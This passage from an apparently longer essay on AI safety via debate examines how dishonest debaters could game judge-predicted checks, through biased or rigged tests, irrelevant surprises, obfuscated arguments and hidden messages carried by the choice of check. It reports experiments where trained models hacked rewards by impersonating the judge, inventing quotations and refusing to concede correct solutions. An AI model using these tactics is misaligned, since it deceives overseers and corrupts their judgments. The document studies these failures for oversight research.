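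A developer could give debate judges something similar by using practice questions with known answers to measure how often callers present a favourable check when they are right and when they are wrong. In the spam example, these rates would be about 99.9% and 64%, which gives the true ratio of 1.6 even if nobody knows how many batches A tried.

### A check built to succeed

The caller also writes the check, and can write one that will succeed regardless of which debater is right. For example, a test might compare a program's output with a list of "correct" answers that the same faulty program produced. The opponent can read the test and object, which is easier if the rules keep checks short. The executor can also run the test on a program with a known bug. If that program passes too, a pass is little evidence that the disputed program is correct.

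A subtler check is right often enough to be credible but is biased towards the debater who calls it. In their 2011 theory of Bayesian persuasion, the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out how much someone can sway a listener this way, even one who knows exactly how the check works.

Suppose the judge thinks debater A has a 20% chance of being right and will side with A at 50% or above. Without a check, A always loses. With a perfect check, A would win 20% of the time. But A can design a check that always comes out favourable if A is right, and 25% of the time if A is wrong. The check then comes out favourable 40% of the time (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25), and A is right in half of those cases. After a favourable result, the judge's estimate therefore rises to exactly 50% and the judge sides with A, so A wins 40% of the time.

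The judge has made no mistake but has gained nothing from the check, because following it is right in 80% of debates, the same as siding with B every time.

A dishonest debater can use a check to mislead the judge only if the judge trusts the result. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* gives the example of a policymaker who wants a firm to invest and can design a central bank's report on the economy. If the bank is fully credible, the policymaker does best with a report that comes out "good" in three quarters of good times and one quarter of bad times. The trusted executor that runs the check gives a debater the same kind of credibility.

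In the basic theory, the designer doesn't know the truth when choosing the check. A debater often does, so the judge may learn something from the debater's choice. If an easy and decisive check was available and A asked for a vague one instead, that counts against A.

### What economic theory predicts about chosen evidence

Economists have studied this kind of inference since 1981, when Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently analysed sellers who can hide facts but can't fake them. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart of one model's projected lifetime cost, where a sensible buyer wonders what the salesman left off the chart.

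Suppose a seller knows a product's quality score, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and can prove it. If buyers assume that a silent seller's product scores 50, every seller above 50 will prove their score. Buyers then realise that silence means a score below 50, or 25 on average, so sellers between 25 and 50 prove theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the very worst sellers have any reason to stay silent.

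A judge can reason about missing checks in the same way. If the judge knows that A tried 20 batches of email and A presents no clear win, the judge should shift the odds against A by a factor of about 450.

Unravelling assumes that the seller can prove everything relevant. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, considered a speaker who knows two facts and a listener who can check only one. Suppose a job applicant has two test scores, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and deserves the job if they add up to at least 100. An employer who checks one score at random and hires anyone with at least 50 is wrong a quarter of the time.

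*A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) lets the speaker choose which true statement to present, as a caller does. In the job example, every applicant would present their better score. With a pass mark of 50, the employer would still be wrong a quarter of the time, because they would hire too many people. Raising the pass mark to 67 would reduce this to a sixth. So the employer does better by letting applicants choose, as long as the pass mark takes the choice into account. By the same reasoning, a judge should demand more from a check that the caller picked than from a random one.

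Cheaper verification may not lead to better arguments. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models one speaker and an audience whose members can pay to verify what they hear. When verifying becomes cheaper, the speaker's best strategy is to give less informative evidence, because strong claims attract scrutiny. Debaters might also become vaguer once their opponents can call checks, although the model has no opponent who could object to vagueness.

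These theories depend on assumptions that fail for the judges the prediction step is meant to help:

- The listener knows what each result implies. Suppose A builds a check that always comes out favourable, but the judge thinks it would do so only 5% of the time if A was wrong. The judge will jump from 0.20 to 0.83, and A will win every debate instead of 40% of them.
- The listener knows what evidence the speaker could have shown. A judge who has never heard of testing spam filters on batches of email can't hold a missing test against anyone.
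- The listener can set a sensible standard in advance. The pass mark of 67 is right only because the two scores are spread evenly, and a judge rarely knows anything so exact about a debated question.

Unlike these simple models, debate has an informed opponent who can tell the judge that a test is missing or biased. That helps if the judge can tell that the opponent is right, but telling which debater is right was the original difficulty with debate.

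### A true result that proves nothing

A dishonest debater can also use a surprising but irrelevant result to make a judge doubt a correct answer. Suppose the judge correctly believes that the water level will stay the same when the ice cube with the air bubble melts. The dishonest debater asks the executor to calculate how much of the floating cube sticks out of the water. Thinking of ordinary ice, the judge predicts about 8 cubic centimetres, but the answer is 18. The debater then argues that since the judge was wrong about the bubble, they shouldn't trust their intuition about the water level either.

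This is hard to answer because it is close to what the judge is supposed to learn from the prediction step. As with the misleading benchmark, the conditional predictions give the best protection. Both debaters expect 18 cubic centimetres, so the result is not evidence for either side.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe a similar trick from the OpenAI physics debates. A dishonest debater made several claims that were all true but together gave a misleading impression. The honest debater had to pick one claim to dispute, but none was false. The team therefore let the honest debater dispute the inference, by arguing about which answer was better given everything both sides had said. In the ice-cube debate, the honest debater could use this to explain that a cube can float higher and still displace the same 90 cubic centimetres of water.

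Even then, the judge may trust their own intuition less, which is partly reasonable, since someone who misjudges one fact about floating ice may well misjudge another. This doubt is a reason to move towards 50%, but not past it towards the caller. The dishonest debater still gains, because a judge at 50% is easier to win over than one who was confident of the right answer.

### A false explanation of a true result

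In the earlier debate about a company's code, a replay of real customer traffic showed only a 1% improvement. The dishonest debater could say that a backup was slowing the server down at the time. If this is a lie, the server's log should show that no backup was running. More generally, an explanation that a debater comes up with after the result should predict something else that the executor can check. If it predicts nothing new, the judge should give it little weight, especially if it contradicts what that debater filed beforehand.

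This uses up time and checks, and the judge may simply prefer the better story. An experiment on rhetoric suggests how much that could matter. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one debate between two language models about a detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In the manipulated debates, one side's arguments used one of four techniques:

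- returning to an early piece of information to anchor the reader's opinion
- logical fallacies
- technical jargon
- extra length

The researchers applied each technique sometimes to the side that was right and sometimes to the side that was wrong, without changing the facts of the story. Overall, the techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

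Typical rhetoric may have a smaller effect than 8.6 points, because Liu and colleagues tested each manipulated debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. But nobody had trained these debaters against human judges, and debaters trained that way might find more effective techniques.

Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was using a trick. Those participants chose that side 48% of the time, while everyone else chose it 63% of the time. Warning judges about particular tricks might therefore help, although people who notice tricks may just be more careful readers.

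Participants were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. But the correct side always spoke first in two of the four stories and always second in the other two, so the two pairs may have differed in difficulty. If order does matter this much, the debaters should explain a check's result simultaneously.

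The most encouraging finding for checks is that, among the 242 participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This fits the idea that judges do better when they have solid evidence to reason from. But it doesn't show that pointing judges towards physical evidence would make them more accurate, since the evidence may have been clearer in some stories.

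### Using up the judge's time

A dishonest debater who is losing can keep calling for pointless checks until the judge loses focus. Capping the number of checks limits this. Barnes and Christiano describe another option, designed for debaters who might keep returning to the same question. After each round, both debaters say whether they will give up a small part of their score to continue. If only one agrees, that debater chooses what to discuss next. If both agree, one is picked at random to choose, and if neither does, the debate ends.

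A similar penalty for checks would discourage those that barely affect the verdict. If calling a check lowers the caller's score by 0.05 and raises their chance of winning by only 0.02, it isn't worth calling. But a dishonest debater will still call a check that is likely to confuse the judge, and an honest debater whose case rests on ten small pieces of evidence has to take the penalty ten times.

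### When every check passes

Even with fair checks and accurately reported results, a dishonest debater can win by making an argument so long that nobody can find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is wrong. A simple example is the earlier claim that a huge number has no factors in any of ten ranges.

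The physics debates showed that such arguments don't require cryptography. As far as the team could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question the team had studied. The debater picks a smaller claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong. They then argue that the claim is true and supports their answer. After doing this many times, the debater has probably collected several false claims that help defend the wrong answer, but doesn't know which ones are false.

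Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. A randomly chosen step will pass a check with probability 0.999. If the argument is sound, every step passes, so one pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.999. Ten passes give a ratio of about 1.01, which would raise a judge's probability that the argument is sound from 0.50 to 0.503. The honest debater would need 500 checks to have an even chance of finding the mistake.

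Plain predictions could make this worse, because a judge who correctly predicts that all ten steps will pass grows more confident in the argument. Conditional predictions would show the judge that the ten passes are almost no evidence for the argument, but they wouldn't help anyone find the mistake.

The judge can't just reject long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano mapped out two honest arguments, and each had about 30 parts when less than half of it was written out. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure about a single small claim, which the team thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

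A check on the conclusion avoids the problem. For example, a quick test can show that a huge number isn't prime without finding any of its factors, and weighing the water that a floating ice cube displaces can settle that debate however long the dishonest argument is. Checks that settle the question are therefore valuable against obfuscation, but the questions that most need debate often don't have one.

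Prover-estimator debate partly addresses the remaining questions. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates it with a large code change. The reviewer suspects a bug but can't find it, so they give low probabilities to the author's claims that each part works. The author then has to supply enough reliable tests to show that the code works, even if no single test would be convincing. In a debate with checks, the debater with the long argument would similarly have to call most of the checks. The drawback, as Barnes pointed out, is losing correct arguments that need every step to be right.

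### What debaters might learn about checks in training

Developers would use debate to train models, so the tricks that matter most are the ones that training rewards. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* gives the best evidence so far. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in the measure of success, and RLAIF is training in which an AI judge provides the reward.

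Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the comparison condition, the model wrote a solution and earned a reward if the judge accepted it. The model learned to insert comments written as if by the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell.

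In the debate condition, a second copy of the model criticised each solution and earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution. The impersonation did not develop, and the judge roughly maintained its accuracy for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the model trained on the correct answers. Accuracy also didn't collapse after the peak, which matters more than the higher peak because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

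This result depended on limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. The researchers think that models trained by debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. A critic may, however, need more space than the word limit allows to explain a subtle mistake.

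Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end of training it rarely conceded, whichever instructions it had, because objecting earned it more reward.

When the researchers weakened the judge by taking away its written reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the other debater of misreading the problem. Giving the other debater a chance to reply made the judge more reliable. An executor would be especially useful here because a program can immediately check whether a quotation appears in the solution.

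Other experiments also suggest that judges are easy to exploit and that the format of a debate can help. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that models can easily learn through training to exploit language-model judges that were not specially prepared to mark mathematics. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* imitated training by generating many answers and keeping those the judge preferred. More rounds of debate made the judge harder to exploit, but improving the critic as well as the model that proposed answers added almost no benefit. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found earlier that training debaters through self-play made judges more accurate on reading questions, in debates where the debaters chose which passages to reveal.

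None of these experiments both let debaters call checks and had judges predict the results, so any claim about how training would affect checks is an inference. Lies that an executor can expose should become rarer because they would lose debates. Debaters would then have more reason to learn tricks an executor can't expose, such as choosing a flattering check or misinterpreting its result. They wouldn't need to try 20 checks in private each time, because after thousands of debates a model could learn which kinds of check usually favor the caller and which ones judges usually mispredict.

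Such habits could spread quickly to new problems. When the DeepMind team trained on only a fifth of the problems, exploiting the judge carried over to new ones more easily than mathematical skill. The team suggests that a judge's weaknesses may be similar on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. A trick with benchmarks might likewise work in any debate about software.

Training could also affect which checks a debater chooses, even when the debate ends with the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows that a debater can often choose between several honest ways to win, and can use that choice to tell the judge something unrelated to the question. The debater may convey very little this way in each round, but it can add up over many rounds. For example, a debater who is right about which of two databases is faster could choose only checks that also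 make one company's products look good, and rewarding correct verdicts would not discourage this.

The developer can at least watch for checks that stop being informative. On practice questions, callers who are right should continue to get favourable checks more often than callers who are wrong. If the two rates move closer together while judges trust the checks as much as before, the debaters have learned to exploit the checks. The developer would then need to update the likelihood ratios judges use or change the rules about who chooses the checks.

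## What experiment would show whether the prediction step helps?

A judge who predicts a check's result, sees it and then reaches the right verdict may have done so only because of the result. To separate the effect of predicting from the effect of seeing the result, an experimenter can show the same recorded debates to four groups of judges.

| Group | Predicts the result? | Sees the result? |
|---|---|---|
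| No check | No | No |
| Check shown | No | Before the verdict |
| Prediction and check | Yes | Before the verdict |
| Prediction only | Yes | After the verdict |

The gap between "no check" and "check shown" measures the value of the evidence. The gap between "no check" and "prediction only" shows whether thinking about a possible test helps even without its result, though these judges also learn that a debater asked for the test, which may itself persuade them. Comparing the two groups that predict shows what the result adds once a judge has made a prediction.

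The most important comparison is between "check shown" and "prediction and check", because these judges have the same evidence and only the prediction differs. Suppose judges are right 55% of the time with no check and 70% of the time with a prediction and a check. If judges who only see the result also reach 70%, the prediction didn't improve accuracy, and a developer should show the result without asking for a prediction.

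For a fair comparison, both groups must read the same explanations from the debaters after seeing the result. In the full protocol, the honest debater can respond to the judge's written reason, which would give the predicting judges better explanations. A later experiment with live debaters could test the effect of those responses.

Judges who predict also spend longer thinking about the check. *Explicitly predicting outcomes enhances learning of expectancy-violating information*, a study of high-school students, controlled for this by having a comparison group make the same judgement after seeing the outcome. Students who predicted first remembered very unexpected outcomes better. If "prediction and check" beats "check shown", the experimenter should add a fifth group that sees the result and then writes down what it would have expected, and why. If that group does just as well, the benefit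 comes from the extra thought, regardless of whether it happens before or after the result.

### Who calls the check

The honest debater should call the check in half of the debates and the dishonest debater in the other half, because predicting might make checks more persuasive regardless of who calls them. Suppose judges in the "check shown" group side with an honest caller 65% of the time and with a dishonest caller 45% of the time. If predicting raises these figures to 75% and 55%, both kinds of caller win more often, but the prediction step hasn't helped because judges are still right 60% of the time overall.

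The main measure should therefore be the net benefit, which is the gain in accuracy when the honest debater calls a check minus the loss when the dishonest debater calls one. In this example, the net benefit is 10 − 10 = 0. When each side calls half of the checks, the net benefit is twice the change in overall accuracy. Reporting the gain and the loss separately is still useful, because a dishonest debater who gains from checks would learn in training to call them more often.

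Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, apply similar reasoning to whole oversight methods. They point out that a judge who believed everything a mostly truthful AI said would be very accurate but provide no oversight. They instead measure how much more reward an AI earns for arguing the true answer than for arguing the false one. If a judge gives a truthful AI's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying AI's answer 0.6, the difference in logarithmic scores is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29. If we treat the percentages in the example above as probabilities, predicting would lower the caller's incentive to be honest from 0.37 to 0.31, even though accuracy stays the same.

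An experimenter can analyse the results as Liu and colleagues did in their rhetoric experiment. They coded each debate as +1 if side A used the trick, −1 if side B did and 0 if neither did, then estimated how far verdicts moved towards the side that used it. Coding the caller in the same way gives an estimate of how far verdicts move towards whoever calls the check. Adding a term for whether the caller is right shows how much larger that shift is for honest callers.

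### Which questions to use

Half of the questions should be counterintuitive and half intuitive. The experimenter can sort them beforehand by having roughly 50 other people answer each question and predict its check. If every question were counterintuitive, judges could do well by always distrusting their first impression. The trick of surprising a judge with how far an ice cube sticks out of the water would then do no harm, because the judge would have been wrong anyway.

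Deciding and partial checks need separate experiments. A dishonest debater who calls for a deciding check normally loses, so only partial checks allow a real comparison between honest and dishonest callers. A smaller experiment could test deciding checks with honest callers only, though the prediction step may add little there.

Forty questions would be reasonable for the main experiment, with each question appearing in every group, with both callers and in both speaking orders. Using both orders for every question separates the effect of order from the question's difficulty, which was not possible in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Both debaters should also get the same number of private attempts at finding a favourable check, because a dishonest debater who picked checks carelessly would make the step look safer than it is.

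### What to measure

The experimenter should record five outcomes:

- Accuracy, meaning whether the final verdict is right.
- Calibration, using the Brier score of the final probabilities.
- Revision, meaning how far judges move compared with what their own conditional predictions require. Judges in the "check shown" group can't supply this, because asking them for conditional predictions would turn them into predicting judges.
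- Time. If predicting takes three minutes, it should be compared with three more minutes of debate.
- Transfer to a related question. After the debate about the bubble, the experimenter could ask about a floating ice cube with a pebble inside. The water level falls when this one melts, so a judge who has merely learned that "the level stays the same" will get it wrong.

The experimenter should register accuracy as the main outcome before collecting data, because testing five independent outcomes, each at the 5% level, gives a 23% chance of at least one false positive.

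Every group should get the same new question, so that the effect of an easier question can't be mistaken for transfer, as it could be in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. That study's rule of one debate per judge is worth copying, because a judge whose first prediction fails may predict more cautiously next time.

### How many judges?

By convention, an experiment should have at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting one that is. Telling 60% correct from 70% correct then takes

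(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 353

judges per group, or about 1,400 for four groups. The net benefit can require far more:

| Accuracy when honest debater calls | Accuracy when dishonest debater calls | Net benefit (points) | Judges in the two main groups | Cost of all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% → 75% | 55% → 65% | 20 | 700 | $13,000 |
| 65% → 75% | 55% → 55% | 10 | 2,860 | $32,000 |
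| 65% → 75% | 55% → 50% | 5 | 11,460 | $111,000 |

The arrows run from "check shown" to "prediction and check". The other two groups have 350 judges each.

An experiment with only honest callers would need about 660 judges to detect the rise from 65% to 75%. Detecting a net benefit of 5 points takes about 17 times as many. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, explains where a factor of this size comes from. The net benefit is a difference between two differences, so its estimate contains the random error of four sets of judges instead of two. For the same total number of judges, each set is also half as large. Together these double the standard error. If the loss cancels half of the gain, the net benefit is half as large as the gain. The effect is then four times smaller relative to the standard error, so the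 sample has to be 4² = 16 times as large.

An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the gain would have only a 10% chance of detecting a net benefit half that size. Gelman calculates that the estimates that reached significance would be more than three times too large on average.

A significant gain with honest callers and no significant loss with dishonest ones would not be enough to call the prediction step a success, because with 175 judges per caller in each group, a loss of 8 points would usually fail to reach significance. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calls it a common mistake to treat such a result as a success.

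*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* set a minimum of 200 judges by assuming a "medium" interaction between the type of debate and the judge's prior belief. With two groups, two callers and about half of the verdicts right, a medium interaction here would be a net benefit of 50 points, which is too large to expect.

Asking every judge for a verdict before the debate as well as after it would somewhat reduce the number of judges needed. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, cite an estimate that this can cut a sample of 1,000 to between 200 and 600. In their own experiments with 13,163 people, asking twice slightly weakened the effects, but they still recommend it in most cases. Debates would probably benefit less, because many judges change their minds.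 In the COVID-19 debates and the first group of technology debates, the correlation between being right before the debate and being right after it was about 0.42 and 0.54 respectively, which would reduce the number of judges needed by about 18% and 29%.

### What it would cost

The costs in the table assume that each judge takes 20 minutes and earns what Liu and colleagues paid, $18 an hour plus a $0.50 bonus for a right answer. The recruitment platform Prolific recommends paying at least $12 an hour (*What is your pricing?*). It charges academics a fee of 33.3% and companies 42.9%, on bonuses as well as hourly pay. If 60% of judges are right, an academic would pay an average of $8.40 per judge, with $6.30 going to the judge and $2.10 to Prolific.

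Some judges won't read properly. Liu and colleagues excluded 31 of 400 for failing a question about the story or reading faster than 400 words a minute, and the table uses the same exclusion rate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* kept only 507 of about 690 participants, partly to balance the groups. Losing that large a share would raise the cost by about a quarter.

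A sensible first experiment would cost about $13,000. It could detect a large benefit from the prediction step, and it would also show how long judges take to predict and whether the dishonest debater's checks mislead them.

### Language models as judges

A language model can judge the same debate under all four conditions, starting afresh each time, so the experimenter can compare its verdicts debate by debate. If predicting changes the verdict from wrong to right in 20% of debates and from right to wrong in 10%, about 235 debates on different questions would be enough to detect the effect. From running the judge a hundred times on one question, the experimenter would learn little about the other questions.

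A judge that predicts the result also writes more before its verdict, and the extra reasoning may help by itself. The "check shown" judge should therefore write an analysis of similar length after seeing the result. The experimenter should also run each debate with the arguments in both orders, because order strongly affected some small models.

Using models also makes it easy to vary the strength of the debaters. This would test whether the net benefit of predicting shrinks as debaters improve, which would make the step least useful for the systems that most need supervision. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues varied debater strength in a small demonstration with 100 school mathematics problems and one judge model, in which some of the debaters had a calculator and the judge did not. More persuasive models had a larger incentive to argue for the truth in debate, but there was no clear trend in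 consultancy.

### A training run

Experiments with fixed debaters can't show whether debaters would learn to defeat the prediction step. To test this, a developer would train copies of the same model under three conditions: no check, a check shown to the judge without a prediction, and a check the judge predicts before seeing it. The developer would then score the models' answers against an answer key not used in training. This experiment doesn't need the "prediction only" condition, because nobody proposes using it.

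Each training run counts as one observation, however many debates it contains. If runs with the same setup typically differ by about 2 points in accuracy, detecting a 3-point difference between two conditions takes about eight runs of each, or 24 for all three conditions. That probably restricts the first tests to small models. The runs should also continue well past peak accuracy, because much of debate's advantage in Google DeepMind's experiment came from avoiding a later collapse.

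### Results that would count against the proposal

The experimenter should decide in advance what benefit would be worth the judge's time, say a net 5 points. A result that isn't statistically significant would not be enough to reject the proposal. With 2,860 judges in the two main groups, the 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points either way, so an estimate of zero would still be consistent with a 5-point benefit. With 11,460 judges, the interval extends about 3.5 points either way, so an estimate of zero would rule out a benefit that large.

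If the experiment clearly shows no net benefit, predicting may change nothing, or it may help honest and dishonest callers equally. The second is worse, since training would then reward the dishonest debater for finding better tricks. It would also be a bad sign if judges improved on counterintuitive questions but got equally worse on intuitive ones, because they would have learned to distrust their intuition without learning when to do so.

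Accuracy could also improve for reasons other than the one the proposal gives, which is that a failed prediction exposes a mistaken intuition. If the proposal's explanation is right, most of the gain should come from checks that people in the preliminary test usually mispredicted. The gain should also largely disappear in the "prediction only" group, whose judges give their verdict before they can find out that their prediction was wrong.
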